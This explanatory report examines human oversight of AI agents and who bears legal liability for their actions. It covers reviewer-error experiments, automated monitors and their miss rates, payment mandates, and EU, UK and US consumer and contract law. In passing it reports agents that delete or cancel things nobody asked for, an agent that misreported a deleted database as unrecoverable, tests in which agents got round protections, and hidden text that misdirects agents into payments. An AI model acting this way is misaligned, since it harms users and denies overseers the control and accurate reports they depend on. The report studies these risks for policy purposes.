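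In the experiment closest to the recruiter's job, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people online to choose three of five candidates to interview, across 1,526 scenarios. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Without an AI recommendation, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

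The participants were not filling real jobs, and the AI-written CVs were deliberately similar. But the similarity shows why bias is hard to catch one case at a time. The recommended candidate was as good as the alternative, so each choice was defensible, and the bias appeared only across many choices.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people checking finished work. Each of the 36 participants did six programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

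Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but if the effect is real, overseers have few reasons to stay alert when an agent seldom fails visibly.

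*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without software jobs, who are more like the householder. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far.

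This is a much better result than the one from Anthropic's testers, perhaps because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain language. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

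Oversight can also help when the agent is easier to manipulate than its user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, such as by pre-ticking boxes. Supervision helped the agents avoid this manipulation, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load. The broadband agent would encounter pre-ticked boxes on many order forms.

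Making people better reviewers is hard. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure themselves, and bonus pay had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An employer should therefore make rejecting an action as easy as approving it, and might hesitate to assign reviews to the staff who are most enthusiastic about AI.

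A better display of an agent's work may not be enough for people to oversee it well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent shows of its work, adding a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and participants who missed an error were more confident than with the original record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and maintain their skill in the underlying work.

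### The time it takes to review everything

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, such as updating records, answering customers and paying invoices. One per cent of the actions are wrong, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each action. All figures in this example are invented.

Reviewing everything takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, which is longer than a working day. If the reviewer catches 70% of the 20 errors, six still get through. That rate is generous, since a reviewer who caught errors at the rate Anthropic's testers did would miss about 17.

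The company could instead review only the 100 actions that are hardest to undo, which takes about 33 minutes. If errors are spread evenly, those 100 actions contain one error, and the other 19 errors go through unchecked. By number of errors, this is much worse than full review. It can be better only if the errors differ greatly in how much harm they do.

Say an irreversible error costs £5,000, while a reversible one costs £20 because somebody soon notices and corrects it. With some of the time saved, the reviewer could also spend 90 seconds on each of the 100 actions, and might then catch 90% of the errors among them.

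| | All 2,000 actions, 20 seconds each | 100 actions, 20 seconds each | 100 actions, 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | 11 hours 7 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Share of errors caught among reviewed actions | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Average errors missed per day | 6 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Average daily cost of missed errors | £1,614 | £1,880 | £880 |

If each action takes 20 seconds to review, the short review saves more than ten hours of work, but errors cost slightly more than under full review. They cost less than under full review if the reviewer catches more than about 75% of the errors in the 100 actions, which is plausible if a shorter queue keeps the reviewer alert.

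The advantage disappears if reversible errors stay hidden. If nobody notices them for three weeks and each ends up costing £500, the daily cost is £4,350 with full review and £10,000 with careful review of 100 actions. The company must also identify the irreversible actions correctly, and there must be few enough of them to review. In Anthropic's sample they made up 0.8% of actions, which would be 16 out of 2,000, but nearly half of that sample was software engineering. The recruitment agent, by contrast, sends 290 rejections for a single vacancy, none of which it can unsend.

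How much human review an agent needs depends on more than its error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A company that compares agents by accuracy alone could underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

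### Controls that need less attention

Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits if customers interrupt its agents less, but the experiments largely support its argument. But removing approval prompts is an improvement only if something else stops the errors. Several other controls could do that, although not all of them would count as human oversight under a law such as the EU AI Act.

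Limits set in advance work equally well however many actions an agent takes. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's own coding agents. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within preset limits on what the agent could read, change and run. Only the other 720 would have needed approval.

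The people who set an agent's limits have to be willing to decide in advance what it may do. Yan had another group write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. An employer may do better than a householder because it can decide once, with advice, for all its staff.

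A person sets a spending limit, but nobody needs to be watching when it takes effect. It is better described as a safeguard that makes human oversight manageable than as human oversight itself.

Delays give people time to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures and distinguishes agents that finish consequential actions before anyone could react from agents that never pause for approval. An overnight delay on the recruitment agent's rejections can count as human oversight if the recruiter knows about it, can see the applications and has the authority to cancel the rejections.

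Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors. In the invented company, a daily random sample of 100 actions has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no errors. But over a five-day week, the samples would contain about five errors on average, enough to suggest that something is wrong. Sampling is also one of the few ways to find bias like that in the hiring experiment, because the reviewer can compare many decisions at once. It can count as the monitoring part of human oversight, but it does little for an applicant who has already been sent a rejection.

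Automated monitoring has the best published figures. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did not get worse as sessions grew longer. In late October the company began turning the check on by default in most Claude apps. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11%. OpenAI's equivalent caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did more than it should. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

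These checks look for destructive commands, leaks and similar dangers, mostly in coding. A tool that detects a command to delete a database might not flag an unfair ranking of job applicants. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Software that checks an agent can support human oversight by sending a person the cases that need judgement, but its checks are not themselves human oversight. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing software denied seven of the 720 requests, and only three of those reached the user. Someone with three questions to answer has time to think about each, but may have lost track of what the agent is doing, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

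Catching every error beforehand is less important when people can undo an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether an action is recoverable, so that people know which actions need the most attention. An undo function can be part of human oversight if a responsible person can use it in time. That person also has to know that it exists, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent wrongly reported that the deleted database could not be recovered.

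## Contracts and payments made by an agent

An agent can often restore a file by itself, but reversing a purchase requires the seller to release the buyer from the contract and somebody to return the money. An agent buying broadband for a householder can read an offer, press an order button and pay within a few seconds. In the EU, consumer law governs how the broadband company presents the offer, contract law determines whether the order binds the householder, and payment law determines who bears the loss if the payment should not have happened.

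### The offer and the payment button

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader must make the consumer aware of certain facts immediately before an online order that costs money, including what the service is, its total price and how long the contract lasts. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the consumer is not bound, as the compliance checklist *Information requirements* notes. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that only the words on the button determine whether it is clear enough.

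When an agent buys something, the customer doesn't see the price or the order button. This leaves two possible answers to whether the company has met its duty.

One view is that the company has met its duty to inform the householder. It displayed the right facts and labelled the button correctly, and it may have had no way of knowing that software was reading the page. The householder chose to delegate the reading, and the law often treats people as knowing what their representatives learn. If a company breached the duty whenever an agent did the reading, householders could buy through agents, keep the good bargains and back out of the bad ones.

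The other answer relies on the directive's wording, which requires the trader to make *the consumer* aware and to ensure that *the consumer* explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. Legislators wanted to stop people from signing up for things without noticing that they cost money. A well-labelled button does not prevent that if only software reads it.

The second answer is closer to the text, but a court would probably prefer the first if the company could not tell that its customer was using an agent. The company's position is weaker if it offers agents an interface built for software, with no page or button, because it has then chosen to sell in a way that prevents consumers from seeing the warning.

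Lawmakers can keep the duty under either answer. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* adopts the principle that the duty continues to apply when consumers use digital assistants. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, accepts in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that contracts made by AI may need a "tailored implementation", but wants consumers to keep access to the information. For example, the agent could show the householder the price, the length of the contract and the exit fee before it orders. The law firm Freshfields expects some of the European Commission's ideas in this area to be tricky to implement, and mentions the duties to state a product's price and main characteristics.

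The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). A page whose tricks work only on software might not count as deceiving or manipulating consumers, but the proposal also covers interfaces that otherwise distort consumers' economic behaviour. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well in relation to AI agents.

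Consumers in the EU and the UK can also withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, whether they or their agent read the page. Exceptions include flights and hotel rooms for fixed dates. EU law now also requires a withdrawal button, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. If the broadband service has already started at the householder's request, they pay for the days they used. Withdrawing from the new broadband contract doesn't restore the old one, which the agent has cancelled.

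### Why the order binds the householder

American law accepted contracts made by machines long before AI agents existed. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the rule in the same words.

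A contract normally requires both sides to intend it. Under UETA's official comments, when machines make the contract, that intention comes earlier and "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. An order placed by a householder's agent is therefore the householder's order. If the company's software accepts it, the householder and the company have a contract, even though no person has read it.

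The drafters were thinking of a car maker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They also foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a difficulty with this approach, quoting the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot supply the objectively shown intent that a contractual promise needs.

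"Find me a cheaper broadband contract" is vague in this way, and doesn't even clearly ask the agent to sign anything. But the company doesn't see that instruction, only an order with the householder's name, address and card number, and contract law generally goes by how things reasonably appear to the other side. Scholz's objection is stronger if the company knew how loose the instruction was, for example because it also supplied the agent.

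The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, wrote its newer Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI in mind. It adopted the model law in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law expressly covers systems that do not behave in a fixed, predictable way. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated action is attributed. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose".

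The guide lists factors that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings for the action and who benefited. The broadband agent's provider may run the software and control most of its settings, but the householder gave it the task and gets the broadband. Under the guide, operating the system does not settle the question, so the order is almost certainly the householder's. An unexpected result does not by itself change this. Any claim by the householder against the provider is a separate matter that the model law does not address.

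A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Businesses can already settle some of the same points by contract, though a householder buying broadband has no such chance to negotiate. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for businesses to use.

### Whose mistakes the law forgives

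Suppose the householder personally uses the broadband company's website and mistakenly orders ten routers instead of one. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The householder must promptly tell the company, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the routers, and not have benefited from them. The company cannot exclude this right in its terms, but it can add a confirmation screen that lets customers catch such mistakes. The comments describe the section as an incentive to do so.

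If the householder's own agent orders the ten routers, this protection does not plainly apply. The comments limit it to human error and call a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error". Such an error is governed by any security procedure the parties have agreed on, or otherwise by their contract and the general law of mistake. The section concerns mistakes made in dealing with the other side's machine, so it may not help the householder to argue that the real error was human because they gave their own agent a careless instruction.

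This made sense in 1999, when the party using a machine was usually a business dealing with a consumer. Consumers who use agents are now in the position the drafters expected businesses to be in, but they can't redesign the software as a business could.

Under general American contract law, a party who alone was mistaken can sometimes get out of a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. The company might have reason to know that an order for ten routers to a one-bedroom flat was a mistake, but it would have no reason to know that the householder wanted a faster connection than the one ordered.

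UNCITRAL's model law includes a similar rule in article 8, which countries may leave out. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, this covers interference by third parties as well as system faults, so it could apply when hidden text on a web page has misled an agent. But article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a company could try to exclude it in its standard terms. UETA doesn't let the parties exclude its protection for human error by agreement.

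Establishing what a company knew is hard if its own software accepted the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer of the software that profited had known or believed, found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. This test works for a program with fixed rules because the programmer decided in advance how it would respond. It is less useful for an agent whose developers never considered the kind of contract it would make, such as one for broadband.

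### A wrong statement and a wrong act

The much-cited case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's wrong statement. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot indicated that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

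Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

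Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, that the statement was untrue, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. The chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website that gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

If the airline's agent had sold Moffatt a ticket at the discounted price, Moffatt would not have needed to prove any of this. The sale would have been the airline's act, and the airline would have needed a reason to undo it.

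The case is much less helpful to someone whose own agent makes a mistake. If Moffatt's agent had read the correct page, misunderstood it and bought a full-price ticket, Air Canada would have made no false statement for Moffatt to sue over. If the agent had relied on the chatbot's wrong answer, Moffatt would have had a better claim, but would have needed to persuade the tribunal that reliance by software counts as reliance by its user.

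### What the bank asks before it pays

Once the broadband agent has placed the order, it has to pay. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires "strong customer authentication" for online payments. The bank must check at least two of three things: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something only the customer has (such as a phone), and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint). The UK has similar rules.

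For online payments, the check must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows the customer both, and the resulting authentication code works only for that payment. If the agent, the seller or a thief later changes either one, the code becomes invalid. For example, the householder's phone might show a €32 payment to the broadband company, which they approve with a fingerprint.

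This rule works unusually well for agents because a person sees two important facts before the payment is made, and software cannot then change them. But the rule covers only those two facts, so the householder's phone does not show that the contract lasts 24 months or that leaving early costs €200.

A customer could defeat the check by giving the agent their banking password and access to the text messages that contain their codes. The agent could then pass the check without the customer. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep these credentials safe, and a customer who fails to do so through gross negligence can bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment.

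An agent can sometimes pay without the customer authenticating the payment, because the rules have exceptions. Banks may skip the check for payments of up to €30 (within cumulative limits), payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. When a seller collects a subscription under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start, later charges don't need a new check. These exceptions make agents convenient, but they also remove the step at which the customer would have seen the price.

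### The American definition of an unauthorised transfer

American law has no general equivalent of this check and concentrates on who pays afterwards. Regulation E, which covers bank accounts and debit cards, limits a consumer's losses from an "unauthorized" transfer, sometimes to as little as $50 if the consumer reports a lost card quickly. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

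The definition excludes transfers made by anyone the consumer gave the card or access code to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds the consumer's permission. If someone lends a cousin a debit card for groceries and the cousin buys a television, the bank does not have to refund the purchase.

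The broadband agent seems to fall outside the definition however the law classifies agents. If the company behind the agent is the "person" who started the transfer, the exclusion applies because the householder gave that company access. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the householder started the transfer, and the definition requires a "person other than the consumer". A householder could avoid the exclusion by arguing that software isn't a "person", but the transfer would then fall outside the definition for the same reason.

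Credit cards come under separate rules, which give customers one additional protection. Customers can dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, regardless of who placed the order.

### Three purchases that go wrong

Suppose the agent orders a mobile data plan when the householder wanted a fixed line. The bank has paid the right amount to the right company, so payment law gives no refund in the EU or the US. European and British householders can withdraw from the contract within 14 days, which leaves the seller with most of the cost. After that, the householder bears the loss. US federal law gives no general right to cancel an online purchase, so an American householder usually bears the loss from the start, unless the seller has a generous returns policy.

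Suppose the agent finds the right service but pays €80 for it instead of the usual €30. If the phone displayed €80 and the householder approved it, the householder bears the extra cost, subject to the right to withdraw. If the householder had instead authorised payments without fixing an exact amount, EU law lets them reclaim a payment made by or through the seller if it was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. They have eight weeks to ask. This rule suits payments by agents because it doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

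In the US, a householder who tells an AI agent to spend no more than $40 generally has to pay anything it spends above that, because no one told the bank about the limit.

If the agent chooses a fake broadband company and the householder approves the payment, EU law treats the payment as authorised despite the fraud. The householder bears the loss unless the card network's rules provide a refund for services never delivered. Debit card customers in the United States are in much the same position, but credit card customers there can dispute the charge.

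The UK goes further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such fraud, up to £85,000. But the scheme covers cases in which a fraudster deceives or manipulates *someone* into paying. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* says fraudsters now need to fool "only the AI we ask for help". If the householder never saw the fake site, a bank could argue that the fraudster deceived nobody. That would be a poor reason to refuse reimbursement, because the scheme gives payment firms a reason to stop fraud, and the money reaches the fraudster through the same accounts whether a person or an agent was fooled.

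The fraudster might instead use hidden text to make the agent send money that the householder never approved. In the EU, a payment without the customer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank must refund it unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, it must normally refund even a grossly negligent customer. An American householder would have to argue that the fraudster, not the agent, started the transfer. Regulation E's commentary protects people whose card or code a thief obtained by fraud, but this fraudster never had the card and only misdirected software that had it.

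The companies involved have reasons to resolve such doubts in their own favour. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions that its agents make for them, and some banks have added terms of their own. According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California was examining in December 2026 whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts. Federal law forbids banks from using their terms to take away customers' rights under Regulation E, so the terms matter most where the regulation gives customers no clear right.

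### Recording what the customer allowed

Part of the difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November. Several companies have designed payment schemes to supply this missing evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digital records that the customer signs cryptographically.

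In Google's original design, the process depends on whether the customer is there at the time of the purchase:

1. If the householder is present, the agent puts together an order and the seller signs it, which commits the seller to the items and the price. The householder checks the order and signs it too. This is the cart mandate.
2. If the householder will not be present, they sign an intent mandate beforehand. It sets conditions, such as a maximum price, the kind of product and an expiry date, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them.
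3. In both cases, a payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

A cart mandate fits EU payment law fairly well because it names one seller and one total, though the bank would still have to accept the signature as strong authentication. An intent mandate for "any provider, up to €35 a month" lets the agent work while the householder is asleep, but it doesn't provide the link to a specific payee and exact amount that the law requires.

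Mandates would make some disputes much easier to resolve. If the agent paid €80 under a €35 mandate, the record would show that it broke the limit. If the bank had received the limit in advance, an American customer could also argue that the bank knew any payment above it was unauthorised. But a signature can't show whether the agent understood the request. For example, a contract that charges €30 a month and a €200 exit fee complies with a mandate that mentions only the monthly price.

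In March the DRCF, a group of British regulators, recommended that businesses help consumers fully understand what they have "consented to or delegated". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a member, plans a framework for agents in finance that covers an agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

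The FCA followed this in November with guidance for firms, summarised in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The guidance mainly covers agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. Firms must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others may need it later as they change. A company whose agent only compares broadband prices could therefore need authorisation after an update that lets the agent move money between customers' accounts.

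## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the broadband agent reads contracts with a tool made by another firm. For the household's old contract, the tool returns two badly labelled dates. The agent picks the wrong one and ends the service a week early, which nobody asked it to do. A flatmate who works from home loses £600 in freelance fees. The old company also deletes the family photos the flatmate kept in the online storage that came with the contract.

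The responsible party could be whoever broke a regulatory duty, whoever must compensate the flatmate, or whoever could have prevented the mistake, and these can be different parties. A fine doesn't restore the flatmate's photos, and the company that could most easily have prevented the loss may owe the flatmate nothing.

| | Main regulatory duties in this case | How they could have prevented the loss |
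|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Train the model to ask when two dates conflict |
| Agent provider | The AI Act's transparency rules, and consumer law towards the householder | Make the agent get approval before it cancels a service |
| Tool supplier | Usually none specific to AI | Label the dates clearly |
| Householder | None under the AI Act | Tell the agent to ask before cancelling anything |
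| Deploying business, if there is one | Consumer law towards its customers, and data protection law | Check the date, or stop the agent from cancelling services |

The last row applies if, for example, a letting agency runs the agent to set up broadband for its tenants. Any one of these small changes might have saved the photos. The agent provider's change would have been the most useful, because it would work no matter what had confused the agent.

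### The duties a household doesn't have

As a private user, the householder has none of a deployer's duties under the AI Act. This makes little difference for the broadband agent, because most of those duties concern high-risk systems. It matters more if a householder asks an agent to choose a nanny from forty applicants. From December 2027, a company hiring staff this way will have to oversee the agent and tell applicants about it. Hiring a nanny probably counts as a personal activity, in which case nobody will have those duties. The provider of a recruitment agent must still design it for human oversight, but cannot make the householder look at the ranking.

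The exclusion makes sense in most cases, since few people would want families to have to keep six months of logs. It removes only the regulatory duty, so anyone the householder's agent harms can still sue the householder.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, places duties on the company that supplies the agent. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do" and must understand and act on the risks. They must explain the consequences of giving the agent more access or autonomy, and make it easy to control. Their terms must not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, which did not specify the changes.

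Consumer law is a useful check on developers' habit of making users responsible by contract. But it mainly protects the householder who signed up for the agent, rather than the flatmate, who did not.

### Whether autonomy is an excuse

Regulators in the UK and the US have rejected the excuse that an agent acted by itself. The four British regulators in the DRCF ruled out "my agent did it" as a defence in their March paper. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF (2026)).

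Neither document creates a legal duty. The duties come from the consumer, financial, data protection and communications laws that the four regulators already enforce. The letter also shows that the regulators depend partly on firms' cooperation. *Latest Agentic Score* quotes its complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (Loosemore, 2026). Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, adds that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A statement about consumer markets is not much help if an agent makes a mistake in someone's benefit claim.

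The CMA has been more specific about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. In the March text of *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which it revised in October, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. However, a business that breaks the law the guidance explains risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers.

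The letting agency therefore can't defend itself to the CMA by blaming the software company. The CMA also expects the agency to test the AI agent, have a suitably experienced person review its work regularly, and correct problems quickly. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent keeps ignoring a shop's extended returns policy when deciding on refunds, and the shop has to change the agent's prompts and workflows. All of this concerns consumers, so a business that loses money because of another company's agent has to rely on other law.

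The Information Commission's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, took the same position in October. It had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely notes that these are enquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach.

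In the US, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued on 25 September that companies describe agents in human terms to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The speech has no legal force, unlike the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Within a week, news reports confirmed that the agency was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models for safety.

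Ferguson's comparison works well when a company runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It works less well for the flatmate, because nobody told the agent to end the service early. Holding whoever gave the instruction responsible would also mean blaming the householder, not the company that built the tool. Ferguson has been reluctant to blame toolmakers before. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr for a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and the FTC later cancelled its order against the company.

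California put the principle into law with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. In civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the flatmate in the broadband case sues in California, this rule binds every party, including the householder.

The law removes the excuse that the agent acted by itself, but it does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A good lawyer would probably have relied on those arguments anyway, because the excuse was weak. For example, a defendant may succeed by arguing that it could not have known the agent would confuse two particular dates.

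### Who was careless

In both English and American law, most claims for accidental harm are for negligence. The flatmate would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal body, published a statement on how English private law deals with harm that AI causes unintentionally. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They conclude that existing law can resolve most disputes without special legislation, according to the summary in *AI liability clarified?*. They also conclude that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's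 *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, though judges may well find it persuasive.

Much depends on what counts as unforeseeable. The draft statement defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output. If unpredictability is part of the definition, a developer can hardly claim that surprising behaviour was unforeseeable. English courts also ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. The model developer may not have known about the contract-reading tool, but it knows that agents sometimes cancel the wrong thing.

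The flatmate's bigger problem is that the £600 is a purely financial loss, which English law rarely compensates in negligence unless the defendant had in effect taken on responsibility for the victim's interests. Many American states have a similar rule. Neither the model developer nor the tool supplier took on any responsibility for the flatmate's work. A letting agency that had promised a tenant an uninterrupted connection would be easier to sue, but mainly because of its promise. The position on the photos is less clear, because English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property that someone can damage.

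Finding anyone who was careless may also be difficult. The householder typed one reasonable sentence. The tool supplier could have labelled the dates better, but thousands of other customers had read them correctly. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at the American firm Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

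Suppose the agent's provider tests it thoroughly and follows industry best practice, but the agent still ends one service in 10,000 too early. In a million switches, 100 households lose their connection, and none of them can show that the provider was careless. The provider could predict that number fairly well and add the cost of compensation to its prices. But negligence law doesn't require it to compensate these households, so they bear the loss.

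### Whether an AI agent is like an employee

Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, even when the employers themselves were not careless. If a human assistant at the letting agency had negligently cancelled the wrong service, the agency would be liable. A person who appoints a human agent is also generally bound by what that agent does within the authority given. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

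English law can't directly apply the comparison between an AI agent and an employee. An employer is liable for a legal wrong its employee has committed, and only a legal person can commit one. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the taskforce's draft statement started from the premise that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. The letting agency is therefore liable if its employee uses an AI agent carelessly, but not on the ground that the agent itself was "careless".

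The CMA's comparison with employees does not change this, because it concerns whether a business has complied with consumer law. A court deciding on compensation for negligence would not have to adopt the comparison.

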